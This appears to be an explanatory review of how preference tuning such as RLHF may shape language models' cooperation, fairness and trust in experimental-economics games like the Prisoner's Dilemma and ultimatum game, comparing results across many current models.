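# Whether RLHF-instilled traits such as harmlessness and fairness distort language models' choices in strategic games

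## The games, the payoff benchmark and the stages of training

Companies increasingly use large language models as agents that negotiate, buy and sell for people, and researchers use games from experimental economics to study how the models behave in such roles. In many of these games, models cooperate, share or hold back when another choice would earn them more. A common explanation is that traits instilled in training carry over into the games. Developers tune models on human judgements about which answers are better, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make them helpful, fair and harmless. The question is whether these traits do affect how models play, and whether they move models away from the choices with the highest payoff.

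Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time in the tenth and last round of the study's cooperation games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt stated the number of rounds in advance, so cooperating in the last round could not earn goodwill for later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting in that round earns more whatever the partner does.

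### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Affonso's version uses payoffs that are common in this research. The first number in each cell is the player's payoff, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Economists label the four payoffs T (5, for defecting on a cooperator), R (3, for mutual cooperation), P (1, for mutual defection) and S (0, for cooperating with a defector). Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. They add the usual second condition, 2R > T + S, under which mutual cooperation gives the largest joint total. Here that total is 6, compared with 5 when only one player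 cooperates.

Defecting is the dominant action, meaning that it earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If the player believes that the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more points on average, a gap that grows from one point when the player is sure the partner will defect to two when the player is sure the partner will cooperate.

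A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. In this game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. The dilemma is that both would do better by cooperating, which earns them 3 points each. Many games have equilibria but no dominant action. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places, so the best choice for each depends on where the other will go. The payoff-maximising choice is therefore, in general, the action that earns a player the most points given what it expects the others to do.

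### When cooperation pays

When the game is repeated and both players know it lasts exactly ten rounds, economists solve it by backward induction, working from the last round to the first. Both players defect in round ten because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing in round nine can change what happens in round ten, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect throughout the game.

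The argument assumes that each player maximises its own points and expects the other to do the same. Without that assumption, early cooperation can raise a player's score even in a game with a known end. One of the fixed strategies that Affonso set against his models was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14 points (5 once, then 1 nine times), and always cooperating earns 30. The best plan, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, earns 32, so only cooperation in the last round loses points.

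Affonso acknowledges that models which cooperate to the end may lack the inclination to apply backward induction. That would explain cooperation in round eight better than in round ten. The last round is in effect a one-shot game, so a player needs only to see that defecting scores 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a game without a known end. Let d be the probability that another round follows, and suppose both players use the grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Continued cooperation is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). A player who defects now gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half with these payoffs. Experimenters control for this threshold.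 Martinez-Martinez and Normann, for example, held it constant while they varied the number of players.

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however likely the game is to continue. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against robot opponents, points out that many people in laboratory games always defect even when cooperation could be sustained, and so earn less than they could. It also warns against treating either cooperation or defection as a mistake, since beliefs about the partner, attitudes to risk, social preferences (a concern for others' payoffs or for equality) and limits of reasoning can all produce it. A high cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player chooses the action that benefits the others, is therefore not a sign of distortion by itself. It becomes informative when the game is played only once, in the last round, or when the researcher knows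 what the partner will do.

### Four other games

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players. With four players, 20 points each and a multiplier of 1.6, every point in the pot returns 0.4 points to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32 points. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) state the general condition that a contribution returns less to the contributor than the amount contributed, which makes contributing nothing the dominant strategy.

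In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division. The payoff-maximising choice is to keep everything. Because the recipient cannot retaliate or cooperate, a gift cannot be explained by the divider's expectations of what the recipient will do.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and both players get their shares if the responder accepts or nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. Real responders sometimes refuse low offers, which can make a larger offer more profitable. If everyone accepts 40 points out of 100 but half refuse 10, an offer of 40 leaves the proposer with 60, while an offer of 10 leaves 45 on average. A proposer may therefore make a generous offer out of fairness or to avoid a refusal, but a responder who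 refuses a positive offer in a single encounter always loses money.

In the trust game, a sender passes any part of an endowment to a receiver, the experimenter triples the amount, and the receiver chooses how much to return. A money-maximising receiver returns nothing, and a sender who expects this sends nothing. Sending is profitable only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which human receivers return about 37%, or 1.11 points for every point sent, so a sender who faces average people makes a small profit by trusting them. Because sending can be self-interested, the receiver's choice is a better test of concern for others.

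### How people play

Studies of language models often compare them with human subjects, who rarely play as pure money-maximisers would. For one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, Affonso gives an average human cooperation rate of about 37%, citing Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. However, Gächter and colleagues reproduce one of Mengel's regressions, in which the size of the payoffs explains cooperation across 73 games, and its constant is also 0.370. That constant is the predicted cooperation rate for a game whose payoff measures all equal zero, not an average over experiments. The match may be a coincidence, but the 37% figure is a weak basis for fine comparisons.

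Direct measurements are mostly higher. In eight one-shot dilemmas, Gächter and colleagues found cooperation rates of 28% to 49% among students at Nottingham and 40% to 60% among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform. When 1,609 such workers each played just one of the games, the rates ranged from 47% to 64%.

Part of this spread comes from the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues describe a game by three ratios: temptation, (T − R)/T; the risk of cooperating alone, (P − S)/P; and the efficiency of cooperation, (R − P)/R. For the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, the ratios are 0.40, 1.00 and 0.67. The closest of their eight games has ratios of 0.38, 0.90 and 0.60, and 38% of the students cooperated in it, as did 40% and 53% of the two groups of online workers. A fair human baseline for the game in the table above is therefore somewhere between a third and a half. Their most robust result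 was that cooperation rises with efficiency, although a money-maximiser would ignore the size of the payoffs as long as their order stayed the same. Students and workers who expected their partner to cooperate were also more likely to cooperate, even though defecting gains most against a cooperator.

Affonso reports an average contribution of 37.7% of the endowment in public goods games, citing Zelmer's (2003) *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, which combines 27 studies and 711 groups. Zelmer found that people contribute more when each contributed point returns more, when they can communicate, when the group stays together and when the instructions frame the task positively. They contribute less as they gain experience and when the experimenter first asks what they expect others to do. A prompt for a language model fixes most of these conditions, often without the researcher intending it.

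The ultimatum figure is the best sourced. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) collected 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a rejection rate of 16.2%. Mean offers in single studies from the literature it reviews range from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan. Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round of Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known end at 10% to 20%, well below Claude Opus 4.6's rate.

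### From base model to assistant

The models in these experiments have gone through several stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict the next word of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate written examples of the answers developers want from an assistant. Preference tuning comes after SFT and rewards answers that people, or a learned judge, prefer. In RLHF, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons without a separate scoring model. Many recent models also undergo reasoning training, which rewards them for solving problems after working through them in steps. Post-training covers everything developers do to a base model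 to make it an assistant. A base model and the later checkpoints (saved versions) trained from it form a lineage.

A finished assistant's choice in a game can come from any of these stages. The text used to train a base model includes stories of people who stay loyal to each other and textbook proofs that one should defect. Affonso attributes the strategic competence his models share to this common text, and their very different cooperation rates to the tuning each company applies afterwards. That is a reasonable guess, but he compares finished products that differ in many ways at once, and he says the comparison cannot identify the cause. To attribute a trait to preference tuning, a researcher has to compare checkpoints of the same model from before and after that stage and find that the choice changes.

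### Three meanings of distortion

Whether a choice counts as distorted depends on the benchmark, and studies mix up three: the player's own payoff, the goal that the prompt assigns, and human behaviour. A model that contributes 8 of its 20 points in the public goods game described above lowers its own payoff by 4.8 points, because the 8 points return only 3.2 to it. The same contribution is close to the human average. It falls far short of the assigned goal if the prompt told the model to make the group as rich as possible, because the group earns most when everyone contributes everything.

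The own-payoff benchmark is the easiest to calculate. It measures distortion as points forgone, but it does not show why the player gave them up. The cause may be a trained disposition (a tendency that training created or strengthened), a misreading of the rules or bad reasoning. The benchmark also does not establish that points are what the player ought to want. Gächter and colleagues call the numbers in their games material payoffs and make no claim about how these relate to utility in a broader sense. A player who cares about the partner's earnings can cooperate in a one-shot dilemma without error.

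If the benchmark is the goal the user assigned, distortion means failing to do what the user asked, which is the failure that matters to someone who delegates a negotiation to a model. This benchmark applies only when the prompt states a goal. Affonso's prompts gave the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice; he planned variants with different goals but did not run them at scale. A model given only the rules has to supply its own aim, so cooperating in round ten breaks no instruction. The same choice would break an explicit instruction to maximise its own points.

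When human behaviour is the benchmark, a model's choices are distorted if they depart from it in either direction. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys studies that fault GPT-4 and its contemporaries for missing the optimal action in simple two-player games, and others that use models as substitutes for human participants in economic experiments. An offer of 40% in the ultimatum game is a success for a model standing in for a person, but it deviates from the backward-induction solution. A model that nearly always defects looks less cooperative than people and perfectly rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but over ten rounds against tit-for-tat it collects only 14 of the 32 points available.

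## How preference tuning could change a choice in a game

### Where the explanation came from

The idea that training makes models generous goes back to early experiments with OpenAI's GPT models. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperated in about 65% of the dilemmas, compared with 37% for people (a weak baseline that Affonso also used), and it favoured fairness more than people did in the dictator game. They took this as evidence about preferences embedded in the model. But they tested only gpt-3.5-turbo, the finished chat model, in June 2023, so we can't tell from their result which stage of training produced the behaviour.

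Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions from 94 standard dictator game experiments and asked how 1,000 people would choose. GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4%, while the real participants gave 30.6%. The researchers suggested that RLHF might have contributed to this overestimate of human altruism. They also named the training text as a possible source and said that the mechanism was hard to determine in a closed system.

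Comparing versions of GPT does not isolate the effect of preference tuning either. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) found that a later GPT model, unlike earlier ones, kept cooperating with uncooperative partners when the prompt cast it as altruistic. But successive commercial models can differ in size, data and tuning at once.

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) still gives RLHF safety training as the likely cause when models offer more than half the sum in the ultimatum game, though a footnote adds "if indeed originating from RLHF". Average offers from the six models tested ranged from 7.5% of the sum for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The study had no base model for comparison, and the explanation is hard to square with such a wide range. GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.2 had both gone through post-training, so the mere fact of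 post-training cannot explain the difference between them. The effect depends on which answers each developer rewarded and how strongly it trained the model towards them.

### From ratings to probabilities

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the standard procedure. It usually begins with a model that has already gone through SFT, which they call the reference model. A reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, gives each answer a score, r. The scores relate to the choices by a simple rule:

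probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly, and a gap of 0.2 means that about 55% prefer the higher-scoring answer. Some developers replace part of the human rating with a model that judges answers against written principles, so the wording of those principles influences which answers score well.

In the last stage, developers adjust the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which requires r − β log(new probability / reference probability) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging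 this gives:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(r/β)

With only two actions, tuning therefore multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting. Suppose a model cooperates 30% of the time before preference tuning, cooperative answers earn 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Tuning multiplies them by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises them to 3.17 and the cooperation rate to 76%.

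Now suppose the prompt includes the instruction "maximise your points" and raters reward obeying it by the same 0.2. The odds of cooperating shrink by the same factor, and the cooperation rate falls to about 5.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the result depends on β.

| β | Cooperation if the reward favours cooperating by 0.2 | Cooperation if the reward favours defecting by 0.2 |
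|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.8% |

DPO aims at the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies.

The formula describes whole answers, of which a game records only the action. An answer that recommends cooperating "because we both benefit" may score well for its tone, and tuning the model towards that answer would also make it more likely to cooperate. Raters may also never have seen a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that case they have not rewarded either action directly, and any change in play has to come from the model generalising what it learned from ratings of ordinary conversations.

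There is some evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from training on games to safety behaviour. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) describes experiments in which a few hundred written examples of game choices turned GPT-4o into distinct types of player. One set of examples followed pure self-interest, and the other added a Kantian preference for acting as one would want everyone to act. The Kantian version also resisted attempts to bypass its safety training far better, with its score rising from 0.22 to 0.84. If training on games can change safety behaviour, safety training could plausibly change play in games, but the experiments did not test this, and they used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning.

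### Preference collapse

In the example above, only 55% of raters favoured the cooperative answer, yet the tuned model cooperates 76% of the time, or 96% with the smaller β. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this preference collapse, where the model puts almost all its probability on the favoured answer. They illustrate how this happens with raters who split 51–49. A model that maximises reward with no penalty gives the majority answer every time. The penalty reduces this effect by an amount that depends on β. The 51–49 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04, so a model that starts out undecided gives the majority answer 60% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% when β is 0.01.

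The penalty also biases the tuned model towards the habits of the reference model. In the top row of the table, the tuned model cooperates 34% of the time, although 55% of raters prefer cooperation. Xiao and colleagues argue that this bias would remain even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. They replaced the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, and the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, another small open model.

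A model that cooperates in nearly every game may therefore reflect only a slight preference among raters. The same process can just as easily produce a model that nearly always defects. Either way, the model's choices vary little across repeated runs. Araujo and Uhlig found so little variation that they cut their repetitions from 100 to 50, but this is weak evidence of this process, since a model can be nearly certain of an answer before any preference tuning.

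*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related narrowing in survey answers. The researchers told three models to answer as antisocial, self-interested people who tolerate harm. On questions about helping others, avoiding harm and presenting oneself well, the models' answers were never less benevolent than the average human respondent's. A model with this limitation would also poorly simulate a ruthless opponent in a negotiation. The researchers connect the limitation to RLHF, but they did not run the same test on base models.

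### Concern for the partner or dislike of the act

Preference tuning could make a model more cooperative by increasing the weight it gives to its partner's points. *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard formula for this weighting. A player who is ahead or tied values an outcome at (1 − ρ) times its own points plus ρ times the partner's. For a player who is behind, σ replaces ρ, where σ is less than or equal to ρ.

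With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, such a player values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − ρ), so it cooperates once ρ reaches 0.4. Against a known defector, it values cooperating at 5σ and defecting at 1, so it cooperates once σ reaches 0.2. This route predicts gifts in the dictator game and cooperation even when the player already knows its partner's move. It also predicts that cooperation depends on the size of the payoffs. If mutual cooperation paid 4 instead of 3, a ρ of 0.2 would be enough for the player to cooperate with a cooperator.

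Bauer and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a one-shot dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4 cooperated in 93% of cases after the first player cooperated, compared with 47% for people, and in 68.5% of cases after the first player defected, compared with 16% for people. Cooperating with a defector lowers the second player's payoff from 10 points to 5 and raises the defector's from 10 to 50. Hope that the partner will cooperate cannot explain cooperation after a defection, because the partner has already moved and there is no later round.

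A strong concern for the partner's payoff would explain a model's choices, but results for GPT-4o make that explanation less convincing. In the experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, GPT-4o's estimated aversion to being ahead was 0.67, nearly three times the human figure of 0.24. Yet its choices hardly changed when the researchers altered the payoffs. A player that weighs its partner's points against its own should respond to such changes.

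Insensitivity to payoffs fits better with a learned aversion to certain acts. Training may discourage betraying, taking or exploiting, however many points are at stake. A model with this aversion would respond to how the prompt describes an action, and it would become less cooperative when the experimenter replaces "defect" with a neutral label. Pretraining text alone could produce the same effect, since people also react to wording. In one set of dictator games that Capraro and colleagues collected, versions differed only in the verb for the available actions, and altruistic choices ranged from 5% with "boost" to 29% with "steal".

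Li and colleagues' survey results also suggest that post-training affects attitudes to harm more than generosity. They compared models with human respondents on 406 questions, using a scale on which zero is the human average. On average, the models leaned most towards harm aversion (0.066) and socially approved answers (0.059), and less towards helping others and optimism about fairness. In the Qwen2.5 family, the instruction-tuned models gave more benevolent answers than the base models at four of five sizes (the exception was the 3-billion-parameter model). This directly compares models before and after post-training, but it covers opinions instead of games and does not separate SFT from preference tuning.

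### Pleasing people and trusting them

People who rate an assistant often reward answers that agree with them or suit them, so preference tuning can also teach a model to please whoever it is talking to. In a game, such a model should keep more for a user it is advising and give more away to an opponent who writes to it directly. A model that weights everyone's payoff equally would choose the same split in both cases.

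Araujo and Uhlig varied whether the model divided money on its own behalf or advised a person who was dividing it. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of $10 to another AI when playing for itself, but only about 20% when advising a user. Three other models also offered less when advising a person, by between 5 and 13 percentage points on average, while the offers of Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 7B hardly changed.

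A general preference for fairness does not easily explain the Llama result, because it would have kept the offers near half in both cases. The result fits a habit of serving the user, but there may be a simpler explanation. A language model has no use for money, so it loses nothing it could use by giving away $9 of its "own", and the prompts gave it no reason to want the money.

Preference tuning might instead make a model too optimistic about people, as Capraro and colleagues suggested. Optimism makes a sender in the trust game pass on more, but it should make a self-interested proposer in the ultimatum game offer less, because a generous responder will accept a small share. It has no effect in the dictator game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous moves, a self-interested player has more to gain from defecting when they are more confident that their partner will cooperate.

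Bauer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate how likely a person was to cooperate, as well as to make its own choices, so we can check whether optimism explains its play as first mover. GPT-4 put the chance of cooperation at 65.3% after it cooperated (the true rate was 47%) and 58.8% after it defected (the true rate was 16%). *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, a later version of the same working paper, also found that GPT-4 Turbo's expectations were too optimistic.

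On GPT-4's average estimates, however, cooperating first would earn about 21 points and defecting first about 34, because GPT-4 overestimated how often people forgive a defection. A player who held these beliefs and wanted only points would defect, but GPT-4 cooperated in 88% of cases, so something besides a mistaken belief must have produced the cooperation. At the true human rates, cooperating first would earn 16.8 points and defecting first 16.4.

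### Obeying the stated goal

Developers also tune models to follow instructions and give correct answers, and both can reduce cooperation. A more obedient model should defect more in a one-shot dilemma when instructed to maximise points, but contribute more to the common pot when instructed to make the group as rich as possible. Even without an instruction, a rater who knows some game theory may prefer the textbook answer to a one-shot dilemma, which is to defect.

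In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) told three models to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run" over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, so a model could not influence them by cooperating and would have earned the most by defecting in every round. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 still forgave opponents who defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated.

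All three models were chat or instruction-tuned, and Meta made both Llamas, so the contrast shows that post-training does not always produce a forgiving player. It does not show that Llama 3 was simply more obedient, because the models had not been told that their opponents played at random, and forgiving an occasional defection is sensible against a partner who might respond to forgiveness. The random play was easier to detect in later rounds, but a model has to detect it before obedience can change its choices.

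Post-training may also push models towards textbook answers. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared base models with their post-trained counterparts at predicting human choices. In one-shot games with two players and two actions, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means predicting more defection. This is only indirect evidence about play, because a model's own move can differ from the move it predicts people will make.

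### What developers ask of a model that negotiates

Developers' written principles give little evidence that they want models to be generous at a client's expense. In its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. OpenAI's rule against lying, in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, covers the assistant's dealings with others on a user's behalf as well as its conversations with the user. Both rules limit how a model may win a better deal, but neither requires it to hand over part of what its client could have won. A model that did so unasked would fall short of the client's goal without following these rules any more closely.

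The rules are less helpful for interpreting most laboratory games, where the model plays for itself and has no client. A developer's wish for a considerate model does not settle whether it should cooperate in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Chen and colleagues argue more broadly that readers cannot tell from the text of published principles how a finished model will trade them off against payoffs, roles and competing interests. They propose measuring this by having the model play the games under different payoffs and roles, and comparing the results with those of people and of a baseline model. In their own experiments, the baseline was the ordinary GPT-4o assistant.

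## Cooperation and fairness across current models

### A comparison of 25 models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. They made 826,990 decisions in 38 games, which ranged from social dilemmas and bargaining to auctions and guessing contests. Most games lasted ten rounds. To keep the models from reacting to words such as "cooperate", he named the actions with neutral letters, following *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). He drew a pair of letters at random for each game and shuffled the order of the options in every round, so that a preference for the letter J or the first option would not be mistaken for kindness or selfishness.

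The models differed most in how often they cooperated. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. Skill varied much less. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, the models succeeded 62% to 85% of the time. Their scores for strategic depth, which reflect how far a player thinks through what others will do, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. These differences in skill are unlikely to explain a 48-fold difference in cooperation.

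The cooperation rates pool ten games, although Affonso's opening figure labels them as Prisoner's Dilemma rates. Four of the ten are Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. In the harshest dilemma, exploiting a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5, while mutual cooperation still earns 3. This violates the usual condition that mutual cooperation gives the largest joint total. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 points a round, so defection in this game can be part of a plan that benefits both.

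### How models respond to their partners

The rates also depend on which opponents a model played. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five repetitions of each pairing. The nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, once each. It is fairer to compare what models did right after their partner cooperated or defected.

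| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 30 points less than the company's larger models. Part of this gap may come from Haiku's partners, which had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6's partners. Haiku cooperated after 68.5% of its partners' cooperative moves and 5.1% of their defections. If it had responded in the same way to partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the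 first round, instead of 37%. Opus cooperated 68% of the time after the first round, so the difference in partners may explain nearly half of the gap between the two models. This is a rough estimate, because partners such as tit-for-tat defect more against a player who defects more.

The larger Claude models' high cooperation rates come from reciprocity. Opus 4.6 nearly always returned cooperation and retaliated after more than 95% of defections. The reply in Affonso's opening figure, in which the model forgives a betrayal, is therefore atypical.

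This is a problem for the idea that harmlessness training makes models cooperate, because a model that had only learned never to hurt its partner would keep cooperating with a defector. Some older models came closer to doing so, including GPT-4 in Bauer and colleagues' experiment, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which were forgiving in a 2024 study by Fontana and colleagues. None of the three models in that study tended to defect first, and overall they cooperated at least as much as a typical human player.

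A concern for fairness fits Opus 4.6's play better, since a fair-minded player can return a favour and still refuse to be exploited. In Bauer and colleagues' formula, a player with ρ above 0.4 and σ below 0.2 would play this way in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But a selfish player would also play this way in the early rounds, when returning favours earns points by keeping the partner cooperative.

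### Offers, demands and trust

In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, at or above the human average, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. An attempt to avoid rejection could explain the larger offers just as well as fairness could.

In the Nash demand game, which has no responder, two players each name a share of 100 points and receive it if the shares add up to 100 or less. Otherwise, both get nothing. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 points, so two of them would leave at least 18 points unclaimed. Here too, caution could explain the restraint, since a demand that is slightly too high earns nothing.

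Affonso concludes that cooperative models do not bargain more softly than others, because the demands models made of each other stayed between 32% and 51% regardless of how cooperative they were. However, only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other. This group left out the four Claude models with cooperation rates around 70%, and its most cooperative member was Gemini 3 Flash, at 56.8%.

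Trust varied almost as widely as cooperation. On an index from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59 on trust, slightly above Anthropic's average, but cooperated in only 19.9% of its decisions in the dilemmas. One would expect trust and cooperation to rise together if training gave models a single general concern for others. Llama also cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which no standard account of fairness or self-interest predicts.

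### Changes between model generations

OpenAI's small models have become much less cooperative. Affonso reports a 33-fold decline in the cooperation rate, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Among the Mini models, the rate fell eightfold, from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 and 6.3% for GPT-5. Among the Nano models, it fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. The defection rate rose from about 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 94% for GPT-5 Mini, so Affonso is wrong to warn that a company switching between these two would find that the new model defects 33 times more often.

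OpenAI's larger models show no steady trend in cooperation. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%, each with a margin of error of six to nine points.

Google's models moved in the opposite direction, with cooperation rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. This is the least confounded of the trends, because the three models belong to the same product line and went through the same set of pairings. The rise may not have lasted, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

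Both companies tuned their models to be helpful and harmless throughout this period, but cooperation collapsed in one company's small models and rose sevenfold in the other's. Such tuning therefore does not have a fixed effect on how models play.

### Cooperation in the last round

In the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who wants only points has no reason to cooperate, even with a partner it trusts, because there are no later rounds in which its reputation could matter. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds (41 of 72 games), Opus 4.5 in 56.3% and Sonnet 4.6 in 58.9%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but in none of its 61 tenth rounds. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47.1% to 1.5% between the same two rounds.

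These figures also pool the ten cooperation games, and defecting is not the dominant action in two of them. In one, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of them go. In the other, everyone gets nothing if the players together take too much from a shared resource. These games are unlikely to account for most of Claude's last-round cooperation, but rates for the Prisoner's Dilemmas alone would be a stricter test.

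The test also works only if the model is told when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reported cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15 of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and initially described this as a departure from backward induction. The second version withdrew that comparison because the models had never been told how long the game would last. In Affonso's study, the models were told the game's length, and each prompt included the current round number.

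Affonso favours the view that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself. He cites the models' written explanations, which mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. This is weak evidence, because a model that has learned to talk about fairness may do so regardless of what caused its choice.

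Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6% of ninth rounds and 56.9% of tenth rounds, so the approaching end of the game made no difference. Since the model usually copied its partner's last move, the tenth-round rate may largely reflect how many partners were still cooperating. It seems to have kept playing something like tit-for-tat in the last round, when it no longer had a strategic reason to. It may value returning a favour, or it may not have considered that the last round is different.

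Smaller models do seem to play the last round like any other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest kept contributing its usual amount in a final round announced in the prompt, at all but one randomness setting. The study suggests that the last-round defection in Affonso's data requires more capable models. Limited capability could explain why small models do not defect, but not why Claude cooperates where GPT-4.1 defects, since strategic depth did not differ systematically between developers.

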